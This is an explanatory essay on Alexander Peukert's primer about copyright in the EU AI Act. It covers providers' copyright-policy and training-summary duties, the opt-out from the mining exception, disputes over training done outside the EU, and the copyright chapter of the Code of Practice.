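# Alexander Peukert's primer on copyright in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act

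## The article, the two duties and the two kinds of law behind them

"Copyright in the Artificial Intelligence Act – A Primer" is a law journal article about two duties that the European Union's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and they must publish a summary of the content they used to train the model. A general-purpose AI model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Its provider is the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark.

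Alexander Peukert is a professor of civil, commercial and information law at Goethe University Frankfurt. The version on the preprint server SSRN is dated 25 March 2024, twelve days after the European Parliament adopted the Act, and the journal GRUR International published the article that June. In *Copyright in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, Peukert (2024) summarises the history of the two duties, argues that the EU legislature merged two different types of law in them, identifies who must obey them, and outlines their content and enforcement. He wrote before the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and before the two duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. He had only the Act's text to work from, because there was not yet an official template for the summary or a Code of Practice, the voluntary code that providers can now sign to show compliance. Peukert later co-led the group that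 drafted the code's copyright rules, according to Goethe University Frankfurt's *AI Regulation Made in Frankfurt*.

### Copyright and the mining exception

Copyright gives the owner of a text, picture or recording the exclusive right to authorise or forbid its copying, and to set a price for permission. AI training starts with copying. Providers typically use web robots to collect hundreds of millions or even billions of texts and pictures, as Peukert notes in *Regulating IP Exclusion/Inclusion on a Global Scale* (2024). Storing that material in a collection for training generally counts as reproduction under EU law, according to Stieper and Denga in *The international reach of EU copyright through the AI Act* (2024). A provider therefore needs either the owners' permission or an exception to copyright.

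The exception at the centre of the European debate is Article 4 of Directive (EU) 2019/790, the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It permits copying for text and data mining, which the directive defines broadly, as the use of any "automated analytical technique" on digital text and data to produce information such as patterns and trends. Anyone may rely on it, including for profit. The article belongs to the directive's measures to adapt exceptions and limitations to the digital and cross-border environment, and it has two conditions. The miner must have lawful access to the work: an open web page or a paid subscription would do, and a copy taken from behind a paywall without permission would not. The owner, for their part, must not have expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner", such as a machine-readable notice for content online. That reservation is the opt-out. Where both conditions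 hold, the miner may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. (Article 3 of the directive contains a separate exception for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out of that one.)

Copyright normally requires the owner's permission, but Article 4 allows mining unless the owner opts out. In his comparison of national laws, Peukert places this rule between two extremes. Unlicensed training is likely to infringe in countries with neither a mining exception nor a general "fair use" clause, while courts in the United States and Japan could find even commercial training permissible. Stieper and Denga point out that the opt-out is likely to fail for works that somebody else put online, since the owner cannot attach a notice to that copy. Peukert also lists as open questions whether an owner can opt out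 after the mining has happened and whether a reservation covers the work as such or only one digital copy of it.

A more basic dispute is whether Article 4 covers the training of generative AI at all. The German copyright scholar Haimo Schack denies that it does, and some others share his doubts. They argue that mining is for obtaining information, while a generative model exploits the intellectual content of works to make products that compete with them. Peukert takes the opposite view in the Primer, and Stieper and Denga agree with him. They answer that copyright should restrict competition by imitation but leave room for competition by substitution, so a threat to an old business model is not in itself a reason to extend protection. That argument is about what copyright ought to do, and a reader could reasonably reject it. The text of the AI Act is stronger evidence, because it requires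 providers to comply with opt-outs under Article 4(3), which would be odd if Article 4 had nothing to do with training. But a 2024 statute is only indirect evidence of what a 2019 directive means, and Peukert himself still listed the issue among four contentious questions in a Kraków lecture, *The relationship between the AI Act and EU copyright law* (Peukert, 2026).

### The two duties and where they came from

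Both duties are in Article 53(1) of the Act, quoted here from the European Commission's text of *Article 53*. Point (c) requires a provider to put in place a policy to comply with EU law on copyright and related rights (such as the rights of performers and record producers), and in particular to identify and comply with opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Point (d) requires the provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training", following a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

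Four recitals accompany these duties. Recitals are paragraphs in the preamble of an EU law that help to interpret its articles without creating duties of their own. Recital 105 restates that any use of protected content needs the owner's authorisation unless an exception applies, and that providers need permission to mine works whose owners have opted out. Recital 106 extends the policy duty to every provider on the EU market, wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage from lower copyright standards abroad, though how far the duty can reach is disputed. Recital 107 calls for a summary that is comprehensive in scope instead of technically detailed. Recital 108 directs the AI Office to monitor whether providers have fulfilled both duties, without a "work-by-work assessment" of the training data. It also states that the Act "does not affect the enforcement of copyright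 rules", which is important to the discussion below.

None of this was in the Commission's original 2021 proposal, which was a product safety law. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by the following spring Parliament was working on rules for generative AI. The first idea was to require transparency about training data. Copyright owners were being asked to opt out of training without knowing which works were already being used, and calls for disclosure grew. In May 2023 João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, reported in a Kluwer Copyright Blog post, *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, that Parliament was considering a duty to publish a summary of the copyright-protected training data. He called the wording "impossible to comply with".

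The amendments Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 (Pingen, 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*) kept most of the earlier text and required a "sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law". In *European Parliament Gives Green Light to AI Act* (2023), Creative Commons cautiously welcomed the provision because it could help owners who wished to use their opt-out. The amendments did not yet include a duty to have a copyright policy.

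Negotiators added that duty at the end of the negotiations. Parliament, the member states and the Commission reached a provisional deal in December 2023 after 38 hours of talks. Within days, Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future analysed a leaked compromise text in *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* (2023). The negotiators had widened the summary to cover all training content. Keller thought this was a clear improvement, since providers no longer had to sort protected works from public-domain ones, a task he called unworkable. He described the policy duty as relatively new. On its face it added little, because companies operating in the EU have to obey copyright law anyway, but Keller was interested in its explicit link between AI training and Article 4.

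The wording then became slightly firmer. The December text required a policy to "respect" copyright law and opt-outs, with technology to be used "where applicable". The version that Parliament adopted in March 2024 replaced "respect" with "comply with" and dropped "where applicable". The Digital Omnibus on AI, a later amending law, changed neither point, as the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026 shows.

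### A fusion of two types of law

Peukert's main thesis is that the Act's copyright provisions are "a fusion of two different types of laws", a phrase quoted in Quintais (2025), *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act*. *Copyright in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a short account of the article by the cultural network Culture Action Europe, explains that copyright is a private right, which owners defend in the civil courts, whereas the AI Act sets obligations in the public interest, such as product safety and trustworthy AI, which public authorities enforce.

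Peukert explained this contrast in a June 2024 essay for the Kluwer Copyright Blog, *Copyright and the meta-regulation of intermediary services and artificial intelligence*. Copyright follows what he calls a property logic, in which each owner decides case by case who may use a work and on what terms. He calls the AI Act "meta-regulation", like the Digital Services Act (the EU's 2022 law on online platforms). It imposes general, preventive obligations on certain companies. Codes and similar instruments fill in the detail, and each company must implement the result in its own organisation. Under this scheme, fundamental rights, including copyright, are treated as values that justify the obligations rather than as the rights of particular people.

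Any single infringement of copyright gives the owner a remedy, but on Peukert's account, a breach of the AI Act requires a lack of generally effective procedures and measures. He adds that the principle of proportionality always applies to the Act's obligations and rules out a zero-tolerance policy, whereas it plays little part in ordinary copyright law.

Suppose a provider trains a model on servers in Germany. Its crawler obeys opt-outs and skips known piracy sites, and the provider answers complaints promptly. Then a software fault makes the crawler miss one photographer's machine-readable opt-out, and the provider copies one of her pictures. Article 4 does not cover that copy, because she had opted out. If no other exception applies, she has a copyright claim, however good the provider's policy is. Under the AI Act, the same copy is weak evidence of a breach, because the AI Office has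 to assess whether the provider has a working policy, and this provider has one. If the fault recurred across thousands of sites and the provider ignored it, the assessment would change, because the provider's procedures would then be failing.

Conversely, a provider that trains only on licensed and public-domain material but never draws up a copyright policy breaches Article 53(1)(c) without infringing anyone's rights. Quintais likewise concludes in general terms that the Act's duties are separate from copyright law, and that failure to meet them leads to administrative fines but does not necessarily imply infringement.

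The wording of point (c) leaves some room to doubt this reading. A policy "to identify and comply with" opt-outs might mean that the provider must comply with every one of them. In that case, a single missed notice would breach the Act too, and the two kinds of law would be much closer than Peukert suggests. Quintais thinks the provider more likely has a duty to make suitable efforts, or perhaps merely to have a policy on file, than a duty to achieve a result, though he leaves the question open. Recital 108 seems to favour Peukert, because an authority that does not check training data work by work cannot enforce a duty that a provider breaches one work at a time.

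Combining the two also creates a legal problem. EU copyright law consists largely of directives, which bind member states, and each state writes them into national law with variations. The AI Act is a regulation and binds companies directly. It is therefore unclear what a provider's policy must comply with when the Act refers to Union copyright law. In the Kluwer Copyright Blog essay, Peukert asks, but does not answer, whether the Act turns provisions addressed to governments into a single EU-wide obligation for companies or whether a provider needs 27 territorially limited policies.

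### The individual author

Peukert ends with a concern about who can influence how the AI Act is enforced. Public authorities enforce it, above all the Commission, and private parties can do little more than lodge a complaint. Copyright owners who want officials to care about copyright have to take part in the Act's advisory bodies, which have few seats. Peukert expects collecting societies (which license works on behalf of many authors) and other large associations to fill them. He writes that the individual author is "invisible in this abstract order of digitality" and suggests that this displacement could become the most far-reaching long-term effect of the approach.

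If, under Recital 108, the Act does not affect the enforcement of copyright, the photographer in the example keeps every claim she had before, and providers have the new duties as well. Peukert grants that this combination appears unproblematic at first glance, since providers simply have to respect both regimes.

However, the assurance has a weaker legal basis than it might have had, because it appears only in the final Act's recitals. Parliament's 2023 draft, as the law firm Freshfields quoted it, put the words "without prejudice to national or Union legislation on copyright" in the article itself, and the Digital Services Act has a similar clause among its operative provisions. The difference probably matters little in court, because nothing in Article 53 purports to limit a copyright claim.

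A bigger difficulty is that preserving a claim helps only those who have one. If the provider had copied the picture on servers outside the EU, the photographer would normally have no claim under EU copyright law. The AI Act's duties would be the main European rules left to apply, and her single picture hardly counts under them. Peukert's worry therefore seems justified for training abroad but overstated for training inside the EU, at least as long as courts there keep the two types of law separate.

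In an April 2026 lecture, Peukert acknowledged that copyright law and AI law differ, but argued that courts should interpret them consistently because their scope overlaps, they share aims, and EU law has to form a coherent whole. One result, in his view, is that a provider should be liable for infringing outputs only if it failed to take adequate preventive measures. Recital 108 does not obviously rule this out, since it protects the enforcement of copyright rules and does not address how courts should interpret them. But an author whose work appeared in a model's output would then have to show that the provider's safeguards were inadequate, which is close to the test that the AI Office applies, and the displacement Peukert described in 2024 would have reached copyright law itself.

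## Who is bound, and whether it matters where a model was trained

Both duties fall on the model's provider, which is only one of the organisations involved. One may crawl the web, another may sort the results into a dataset, a third may train a model on the dataset, and a fourth may build a product on the model. The Act calls this product an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, while GPT-4 is a model. Quintais compares the model to an engine and the system to the car around it.

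Article 53 exempts open-source providers from some documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and provide a training summary. These duties also apply to small companies, although the Act allows them simpler ways to comply. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model, training it further for a particular use, is responsible only for its own modification. The Act does not cover a model developed solely for scientific research until someone puts it on the market.

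A software company that builds a chatbot for lawyers on a model licensed from a larger firm has neither duty. A company that makes both the model and the system, as OpenAI does, has both duties as the model's provider. The Primer argues, in a passage that Quintais quotes and agrees with, that compliance requires "access to and control over the model", which only the model provider has. The chatbot's builder cannot inspect the training data or remove a work from it. This reasoning is convincing for training but weaker for outputs, because the builder can filter the chatbot's answers, and infringing answers mostly appear only once a model is running inside a system. If the copyright policy has to cover outputs as well as training, leaving out system builders is a real limitation.

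### The gap upstream

The two duties also do not apply to organisations that only collect data. Common Crawl crawls the web and publishes the results. LAION, a German non-profit, published a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images with accompanying data, and commercial image generators have trained on its datasets. Publishing this data does not make either organisation the provider of a model.

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION in Hamburg for using one of his pictures. In September 2024 the regional court ruled for LAION under the exception for scientific research, which copyright owners cannot opt out of. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Kneschke vs. LAION* adds that LAION cannot be fined under the AI Act for its dataset, since it is not a provider. The European Copyright Society (2025) therefore wants the boundary between the two mining exceptions clarified, so that model providers cannot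 rely on research training to avoid the stricter conditions of Article 4.

How much this gap matters depends on what the dataset contains. LAION's dataset consists mostly of links, so a provider that trains on it has to download the images itself, and its crawler can then check for opt-outs. A provider that takes the text of web pages from Common Crawl's archive doesn't need to visit the original sites. Quintais finds it hard to see how a provider could ensure an effective opt-out for material that others have lawfully collected. But Article 53(1)(c) requires the provider to identify and comply with opt-outs, and this duty is not limited to those its own crawler encounters. The provider probably keeps its duty when it uses third-party data but may be unable to carry it out, because nothing in the Act obliges the dataset's maker to pass on opt-out notices. To address this, early drafts of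 the Code of Practice called on providers to check how dataset makers had treated opt-outs.

### Recital 106 and its three readings

Nobody disputes that the Act binds an American company that puts a model on the EU market. The dispute is over which opt-outs the company's copyright policy must respect if it did all its training in the United States.

Under the principle of territoriality, a country's copyright law governs only acts of use that take place there, so American law governs copying in Virginia. Peukert points out that if no other rule applied, providers could train a model in a country with permissive rules and release it worldwide, and countries would have a reason to compete for providers by lowering protection.

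Recital 106 is meant to stop this by applying the duty to have a copyright policy "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place. But Article 53 does not mention training abroad, a mismatch that *All AIs on the EU* (2025) also notes.

Peukert gives the example of a provider in Japan that trains a model on Japanese servers, using only websites hosted in Japan. He says it is "far from clear" whether the provider must show that this training complied with EU copyright law before offering the model in the EU. He distinguishes a minimalist, a maximalist and an intermediate reading, as he also does in the Primer.

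A hypothetical company crawls 1,000 websites from Virginia, stores the copies and trains a model on them there, and then offers the model in the EU. Of the 1,000 sites, 200 carry a machine-readable opt-out, and 60 of those are on servers in the EU.

| Reading | When the policy must respect an opt-out | Opt-outs to honour |
|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | The copying for training takes place in the EU | 0 |
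| Maximalist | The provider places the model on the EU market | 200 |
| Intermediate | The website is on a server in the EU | 60 |

If the company moved its whole operation to Frankfurt, the minimalist figure would rise from 0 to 200, because EU copyright law would then govern every copy, including copies of websites hosted in Japan. The maximalist figure would stay at 200. The intermediate reading would make sense in Frankfurt only as an addition to ordinary copyright law, because on its own it would require the company's policy to respect 60 opt-outs while copyright law required the company to respect all 200.

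### The minimalist reading

Peukert gives two textual arguments for the minimalist reading. First, Article 53(1)(c) refers to opt-outs expressed "pursuant to" Article 4(3) of the copyright directive. Article 4 does not apply on Japanese territory, so a notice on a Japanese website is not an opt-out of that kind. Second, EU copyright law protects only against uses in the EU, so a policy to comply with that law can logically cover only those uses.

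The argument about Japanese notices seems weak. If a company in Paris copied the Japanese website onto a French server, it would need an exception under EU law, and the notice could prevent it from relying on Article 4. A notice on a Japanese website can therefore be an opt-out under Article 4(3), because under territoriality the place of copying matters, not the location of the notice.

The argument about uses in the EU is much stronger, and Quintais builds on it. He finds it odd to penalise a provider for not complying with EU copyright law when it has obeyed the copyright law that applied to its copying. He also objects to the maximalist use of recital 106. The EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that a recital cannot create rights or duties, and he thinks this one goes beyond the article it is supposed to explain by extending the opt-out rule to places where it would not otherwise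 apply.

If Quintais is right, the purpose of recital 106 is unclear. Stieper and Denga consider whether the words "regardless of the jurisdiction" mean only that every provider must have a policy, wherever it trained its model, while the normal rules on territory determine what the policy must contain. Our Virginia company would then need a policy, but that policy could ignore all 200 opt-outs. Stieper and Denga reject this reading because they think the legislature added the words deliberately to bind every provider to EU standards. The recital's concern about "lower copyright standards" supports them, since the Virginia company could otherwise write a policy and still benefit from those lower standards.

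In October 2023, a negotiating paper from the Spanish presidency of the Council, which represents the member states, referred to training in compliance with "applicable Union copyright law". Stieper and Denga cite the word "applicable" in support of the narrower view, but it does not appear in the final Article 53(1)(c). The negotiators may have wanted a wider duty or may have just thought the word unnecessary, so the drafting history is weak evidence.

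### The maximalist reading

Supporters of the maximalist reading can start from Article 2(1)(a), which is binding and applies the Act to providers regardless of where they are established. Quintais reports that Giuseppe Abbamonte derives a "market entry requirement" from this provision. Peukert notes that EU competition law and the Digital Services Act also reach foreign companies whose conduct affects the EU market. On this view, Article 53 creates the duty, and the recital only helps to explain its scope.

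Stieper and Denga make the most developed case. They compare the Act to a supply chain law, which can make access to a market depend on how a company produced its goods abroad. The EU bars the sale within its market of a model made in a certain way, without declaring that copying in Virginia infringes a European copyright. They conclude that the principle of territoriality formally remains intact. They also accept the consequence that an American author's opt-out in the United States can count against an American provider that wants to sell in the EU.

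Stieper and Denga add an economic argument. A provider that ignores opt-outs saves licence fees and negotiation costs, which gives it an advantage over a competitor that trains in the EU. The provider is also best placed to prevent unauthorised use, because it controls both the training and the decision to enter the European market. Authors could otherwise protect themselves only by withholding their work or competing with crawlers over security technology, which Stieper and Denga consider wasteful.

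One difficulty with the supply chain comparison is that product safety law normally protects the people who use a product, and a chatbot does not become more dangerous to its users when its maker ignores a photographer's opt-out. Stieper and Denga admit that this use of product safety law is new but reply that nothing in EU law forbids it. They seem right on that point, since the legislature may attach conditions to market access for reasons other than safety.

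The other difficulty is whether the legislature did so in Article 53. A provider must have a policy "to comply with Union law on copyright", and one can ordinarily comply only with a law that applies. On the maximalist reading, the phrase means that the provider must act as if EU law had applied to its training. Two German commentators whom Stieper and Denga cite, David Bomhard and Jonas Siglmüller, call this "hypothetical" compliance, with an exclamation mark. A court could read the article that way, particularly in light of the recital, but the legislature could easily have written the requirement into the article itself.

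On balance, the maximalist reading better fits the purpose of recital 106, while the minimalist reading better fits the words of Article 53. A recital cannot create duties, but courts may use one to choose between two possible meanings of an article. The maximalist reading therefore fails if the words of Article 53 cannot bear the wider meaning.

### The intermediate reading

Counting only websites on EU servers looks like a compromise, and Peukert says in his comparative article only that "one could also consider" this approach. Some accounts go further and present it as his own solution. Stieper and Denga cite the Primer for a focus on works hosted in the EU, and Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*, a post on private lawsuits, reports that he suggests it.

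Peukert sees two advantages in this reading. It fits the subject of Article 53(1)(c), which is crawlers visiting websites and notices meant to keep them out. It also reflects the practical power that the opt-out gives owners to control access to their content. If owners exercise that control on a server in the EU, it seems fair to him that a provider should respect it even when training takes place elsewhere.

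Peukert acknowledges the problem that a server's location is a "more or less random" connection. A German photographer's opt-out would not count if she kept her portfolio with an American hosting company, while a Japanese publisher that rented space in a Dublin data centre would be protected. Peukert replies that owners who care most about AI training, such as press publishers, could move their content to servers in the EU. This is reasonable for a large newspaper, but it does little for a photographer who sells through platforms she does not control.

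The Kluwer post objects that the distinction has no basis in the legal text. This objection is hard to answer, because neither Article 53 nor recital 106 mentions servers, and the recital's phrase "regardless of the jurisdiction" is an awkward basis for a rule that depends on which jurisdiction a server is in. The post also rejects the minimalist reading as contrary to the recital's wording.

Quintais initially raised a different objection, that the intermediate reading might be unnecessary. In his article of January 2025, he argued that scraping can have a clear enough connection with EU territory for ordinary copyright law to apply. If so, the Virginia company might have to honour the 60 opt-outs on EU servers even under the minimalist reading. Stieper and Denga would presumably still put the number at zero, because they find no use in the EU where a company controls the copying from the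 United States and stores the works there. Their account seems more natural, since the company makes its copy in Virginia even if the original page is in Frankfurt. But the disagreement makes the minimalist figure of zero less certain than it looks.

By June, Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, had become more doubtful about relying on servers at all. The paper is a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a think tank that received funding for the project from Meta and Google. Many websites use content delivery networks, which keep copies on servers around the world. A crawler in Virginia that requests a page from a Frankfurt newspaper may therefore receive it from a machine in Virginia, and it is unclear whether that newspaper still belongs among the 60. Quintais cites *Wintersteiger*, a 2012 case in which the Court of Justice refused to use a server of "uncertain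 location" to decide which court could hear a dispute. The case does not directly decide how to apply the AI Act, but the practical problem is the same.

For a provider planning a crawl, the safest course is to honour all 200 opt-outs, which satisfies every reading. The company would have to exclude 140 more websites than under the intermediate reading. Peukert gives similar advice. He writes that the Act "arguably" extends EU copyright law to training abroad, and that a provider with global ambitions should follow the strictest rules among the countries where it wants to release its model. He expects a "race to the top" as a result. His advice is about managing legal risk, however, and does not settle which reading is correct.

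Providers can also agree to a wider duty than the law imposes. Quintais favours this "voluntary extraterritoriality", in which a provider commits through the Code of Practice to respect EU opt-outs wherever it trains its models. Early drafts of the Code pointed in that direction. By the third draft, as Quintais observed, the drafters had removed any mention of recital 106, and it was unclear whether the remaining commitments covered training outside the EU.

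### Whether copyright law itself reaches training abroad

Even the maximalist reading, as Stieper and Denga defend it, would give the photographer no copyright claim over copying in Virginia. Eleonora Rosati goes further and argues, in Quintais's summary, that copying for training is "functionally" essential to a model, so if the provider offers the model in the EU, the copying is part of a broader process connected with the EU and may fall under EU law. She draws on Court of Justice cases on where an infringement took place.

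Quintais replies that copying works to train a model and offering the finished model are separate acts, and that both copyright law and the AI Act treat them differently. Stieper and Denga are sympathetic to a wide scope for the AI Act, but they agree with him that later offering a model in the EU does not bring the earlier copying under EU copyright law. This is a serious problem for Rosati's argument. If selling the result were enough to make a country's copyright law apply to the copying, territoriality would hardly limit copyright's reach in any industry that copies works in one country to make products for another.

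According to the German site urheber.info, scholars generally agree that European copyright law does not cover training abroad, but the site proposes another basis for applying German law. If a model contains copies of the works used to train it, then offering the model to users in Germany makes those works available there, and German law applies to that act. This argument does not require the training to have taken place in Europe, but it depends on the disputed claim that the model contains copies.

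In the spring of 2026, Peukert still treated the territorial reach of EU copyright law as unsettled. In a Tokyo lecture, *Copyright vs. AI in the European Union*, Peukert (2026) quoted recital 106 when describing the scope of the AI Act and separately asked whether EU copyright law also applies to training copies made in third countries. Three weeks later, in Kraków, he ended his slides by asking whether the recital was "a valid argument" for applying EU copyright law to those copies.

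## What a copyright policy must contain

Article 53(1)(c) does not list what a copyright policy must contain. It leaves open how reliable the policy must be, which national laws it must follow, which opt-outs a crawler must recognise, and whether the policy covers the model's output. Peukert raised some of these questions in 2024. He then helped to answer them by writing the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice with Céline Castets-Renard, a legal scholar at the University of Ottawa.

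Peukert and Castets-Renard note in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the chapter is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act and does not amount to compliance with copyright law, which the courts interpret.

### How the Code came about

The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code, and they worked from a public consultation with more than 400 participants. Drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version followed on 10 July 2025, two months late and about three weeks before the duty began to apply.

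Goethe University Frankfurt attributes the delay mainly to coordination between the drafters and the Commission, whose influence on the Code "can hardly be overstated". The drafters sent everything through the Commission's hierarchy before publishing it, and sometimes received detailed comments. They also needed the Commission and the member states to approve the Code, which would otherwise have had no legal effect. The chairs signed confidentiality declarations that bar them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees. It is therefore hard to know which sentences Peukert would have chosen himself, and the Code is only weak evidence of how he reads the Act.

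Peukert kept a public diary of his outside meetings because private talks with interested parties risked undue influence. Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert* includes at least nine meetings with AI companies, among them OpenAI (twice), Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba. It also includes five with copyright owners or their associations: Getty Images, the German press agency dpa (twice), a confederation of music publishers, and STM, which represents academic publishers. In the last week of June 2025, he discussed the final version with the governments of Germany, Italy and Finland.

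AI companies also had their own workshops with the chairs, while other participants mostly had to rely on plenary sessions and written comments. Critics writing in Verfassungsblog (2025) complained that the process had nearly 1,000 participants but no structured rules, transparency or democratic safeguards. Peukert's diary helps with a small part of that complaint, since it gives dates and topics but not what anyone asked for. Still, the AI companies clearly did not get everything they wanted, and several late changes to the text favoured copyright owners.

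### A document, an effort or a result

Under Peukert's 2024 account, providers effectively have a duty to make adequate efforts, which is more than having a policy on file but less than complying with every opt-out. If a policy on file were enough, a provider could write a good one and ignore it, a possibility Quintais calls unsatisfactory and partly at odds with recital 106, which refers to complying with opt-outs.

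Measure 1.1 of the Code requires signatories to draw up a copyright policy, keep it up to date and implement it. They must describe it in a single document and make particular people or departments responsible for it.

The Code is less clear about whether signatories must achieve a result or only make an effort. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), published in March, called for "reasonable efforts" to avoid piracy sites and "best efforts" to follow newer kinds of opt-out. The final text removed both phrases and commits signatories to do these things. But its measures on crawling begin "in order to help ensure", where the draft's began "in order to ensure". Signatories are therefore probably promising to take specific steps, not guaranteeing that no protected work will slip through. This is close to Peukert's position in 2024, although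 the steps leave less room for excuses than that position might have suggested.

The Code also applies proportionality more narrowly than Peukert's 2024 account, which extended it to all the Act's obligations. The Code's March draft scaled all its commitments to a provider's "size and capacities". The final text scales only those "that require proportionate measures", and only the measure on output safeguards uses the word "proportionate". A start-up with five employees therefore has to follow the same opt-out instructions as Google. This seems reasonable, because following a machine-readable instruction costs little, whereas testing a model for infringing outputs can be expensive.

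### One policy and 27 copyright laws

In his 2024 essay for the Kluwer Copyright Blog, Peukert left open whether a provider needs one policy or 27, one for each member state. He also left open which parts of the copyright directives the Act turns into duties for companies. These could be only the provisions that are clear, precise and unconditional, or also those that harmonise national law only in part.

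Under the Code, a signatory writes one policy for all the models it places on the EU market. Before it does anything relevant to copyright in a member state, such as copying works there, it must check that its measures comply with that state's version of EU copyright law. A company that collects data in Ireland and trains in Germany would have to check its policy against both countries' laws.

This arrangement makes the meaning of "Union law on copyright" in Article 53(1)(c) a less urgent question but doesn't settle it. It also ties the national checks to acts "in the territory of the relevant Member State", and the chapter never mentions recital 106. Providers that train abroad therefore get little help with the dispute over that recital, even though Peukert had discussed the Code's territorial scope with the Lisbon Council in June 2025.

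### Paywalls and piracy sites

Measure 1.2 sets two rules for crawling, based on Article 4's condition of lawful access. A signatory must not get around technical barriers such as paywalls. It must also keep its crawlers away from websites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the wider European Economic Area recognise as "persistently and repeatedly" infringing copyright on a commercial scale. The measure provides for a public list of links to the relevant national lists.

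Goethe University Frankfurt presents this as the end of a "Wild West approach" in which some companies deliberately trained on well-known piracy sites. The measure should stop the most blatant cases, but it depends on a European authority having already acted. If a new piracy site appears in March and a court first rules against it in September, a signatory can crawl it until then without breaching this part of the Code. Copyright law could still treat the copies as unlawful, because the lack of a ruling against the site doesn't make access to a pirated book lawful.

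### Opt-outs that a crawler can read

Website owners commonly use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what to skip. A crawler checks the file for lines addressed to it before collecting pages. Measure 1.3 commits signatories to use crawlers that read and follow these instructions, under a technical standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force.

A robots.txt file works well for a newspaper that runs its own website but badly for a photographer who sells through platforms. The platform controls the file, and instructions for a site or folder do not travel with a picture when somebody copies it elsewhere. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* makes the same point about music and film. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for access to knowledge, had joined copyright owners in asking for a firm commitment to other machine-readable opt-outs.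 The drafters had resisted, arguing that robots.txt was the only international standard available, but they agreed to the commitment in the final version.

Open Future (2026) counts two operational commitments in Measure 1.3, one to follow robots.txt and one to follow other appropriate protocols. The second could cover a notice in a picture's metadata, which would stay with the file unless someone removed it. But it applies only to protocols that either have been adopted by a standards body or are state of the art, widely used by copyright owners and generally agreed in a process run at EU level, so it would not cover a notice in a format that a photographer devised herself.

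There are many ways to reserve rights. Quintais mentions tools from the company Spawning, Google's own control for AI training and a crawl blocker from Cloudflare. A crawler cannot reasonably follow every notice that anyone invents, so someone has to choose among them, and the firm commitment has little effect until that happens. The Commission opened a consultation on the choice in December 2025, as SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025) reports, and held a workshop on 2 June 2026. CEPIC's *European Commission publishes summary report following TDM opt-out protocol workshop* describes the resulting report as a step in a "continuing discussion". COMMUNIA won better wording, but how much it helps in practice depends on how that discussion ends.

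Courts and scholars also disagree about whether an ordinary sentence in a website's terms, such as "no AI training", counts as an opt-out. The Hamburg regional court suggested in the LAION case that it could. Quintais disagrees, because the directive's recital 18 mentions terms and conditions only as an example of machine-readable means. In 2025 the appeal court applied a stricter standard, holding that a machine must be able to interpret the text in an automated process and not merely capture it, according to Morgan Lewis' *AI and copyright judicial landscape in Germany* (2026). The Federal Supreme Court scheduled a hearing in the case for 3 September 2026.

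The appeal court's test may help copyright owners more in future than it did in this case, because current language models can easily interpret a plain sentence. But this does not settle whether a provider must run such a model over the terms of every website it crawls.

In his Kraków lecture, Peukert argued that only technical protocols readable by crawlers are "machine-readable", and he cited Measure 1.3 to support this reading of the copyright directive. The measure is weak support because he co-wrote it and its second paragraph leaves copyright owners free to opt out "in any appropriate manner". The Code can show what a provider has to do to satisfy the AI Office, but its own terms prevent it from narrowing the directive. A signatory could therefore follow the Code, miss an opt-out written in a website's terms and still lose a copyright case.

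### Datasets that somebody else collected

Measure 1.3 covers crawling by the signatory or on its behalf. This includes crawling by a contractor the signatory hires, but normally not crawling by an independent organisation such as Common Crawl.

Under a separate measure in the March draft, a provider that used material crawled by others would have had to make "reasonable efforts" to find out whether the crawlers had followed robots.txt, for example by reading the dataset's website or asking its maker. It would not have had to check individual works. The final Code has no such measure. COMMUNIA reports that the chair had considered dropping these checks because every category of stakeholder had criticised them.

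The final text of the Code contains only a reminder that copyright law, including the opt-out rule, still applies when signatories train on content that third parties have crawled. This preserves copyright owners' claims but does not require providers to do anything. The check deleted from the earlier draft was modest, since a provider could have passed it by asking a question and receiving an unhelpful reply. Removing it still leaves the Code narrower than Article 53(1)(c), which is not limited to a provider's own crawling. If a signatory trained largely on other people's datasets and made no enquiries, the AI Office would have good reason to look beyond the Code.

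### What the model produces

The Act refers to a policy to comply with copyright law in general, so Quintais thinks it could conceivably cover outputs as well as training. He finds it unclear, however, how this would work once the model is part of a system. The Primer's point about control applies here in reverse, because the model's provider can hardly moderate a chatbot that another company designs and runs.

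The drafters changed their approach to this problem in each version. According to COMMUNIA, the first draft included measures for the finished system that would in effect have required filters to block outputs similar to existing works. AI companies and civil society groups objected. Such filters can restrict free expression, because software cannot easily distinguish an infringing copy from a lawful parody or quotation. The second draft applied the measure to the model instead, but still targeted similarity. The third addressed memorisation, which occurs when a model retains training material closely enough to reproduce it. The drafters later dropped memorisation as well, because it is a technical term without a legal definition.

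In the final version of Measure 1.4, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content "in an infringing manner". They also commit that their terms will prohibit infringing uses. Providers of open-source models only have to warn users against such uses in the documentation, because an open-source licence cannot prohibit them. The measure applies whether the provider builds the final product itself or supplies the model to another company.

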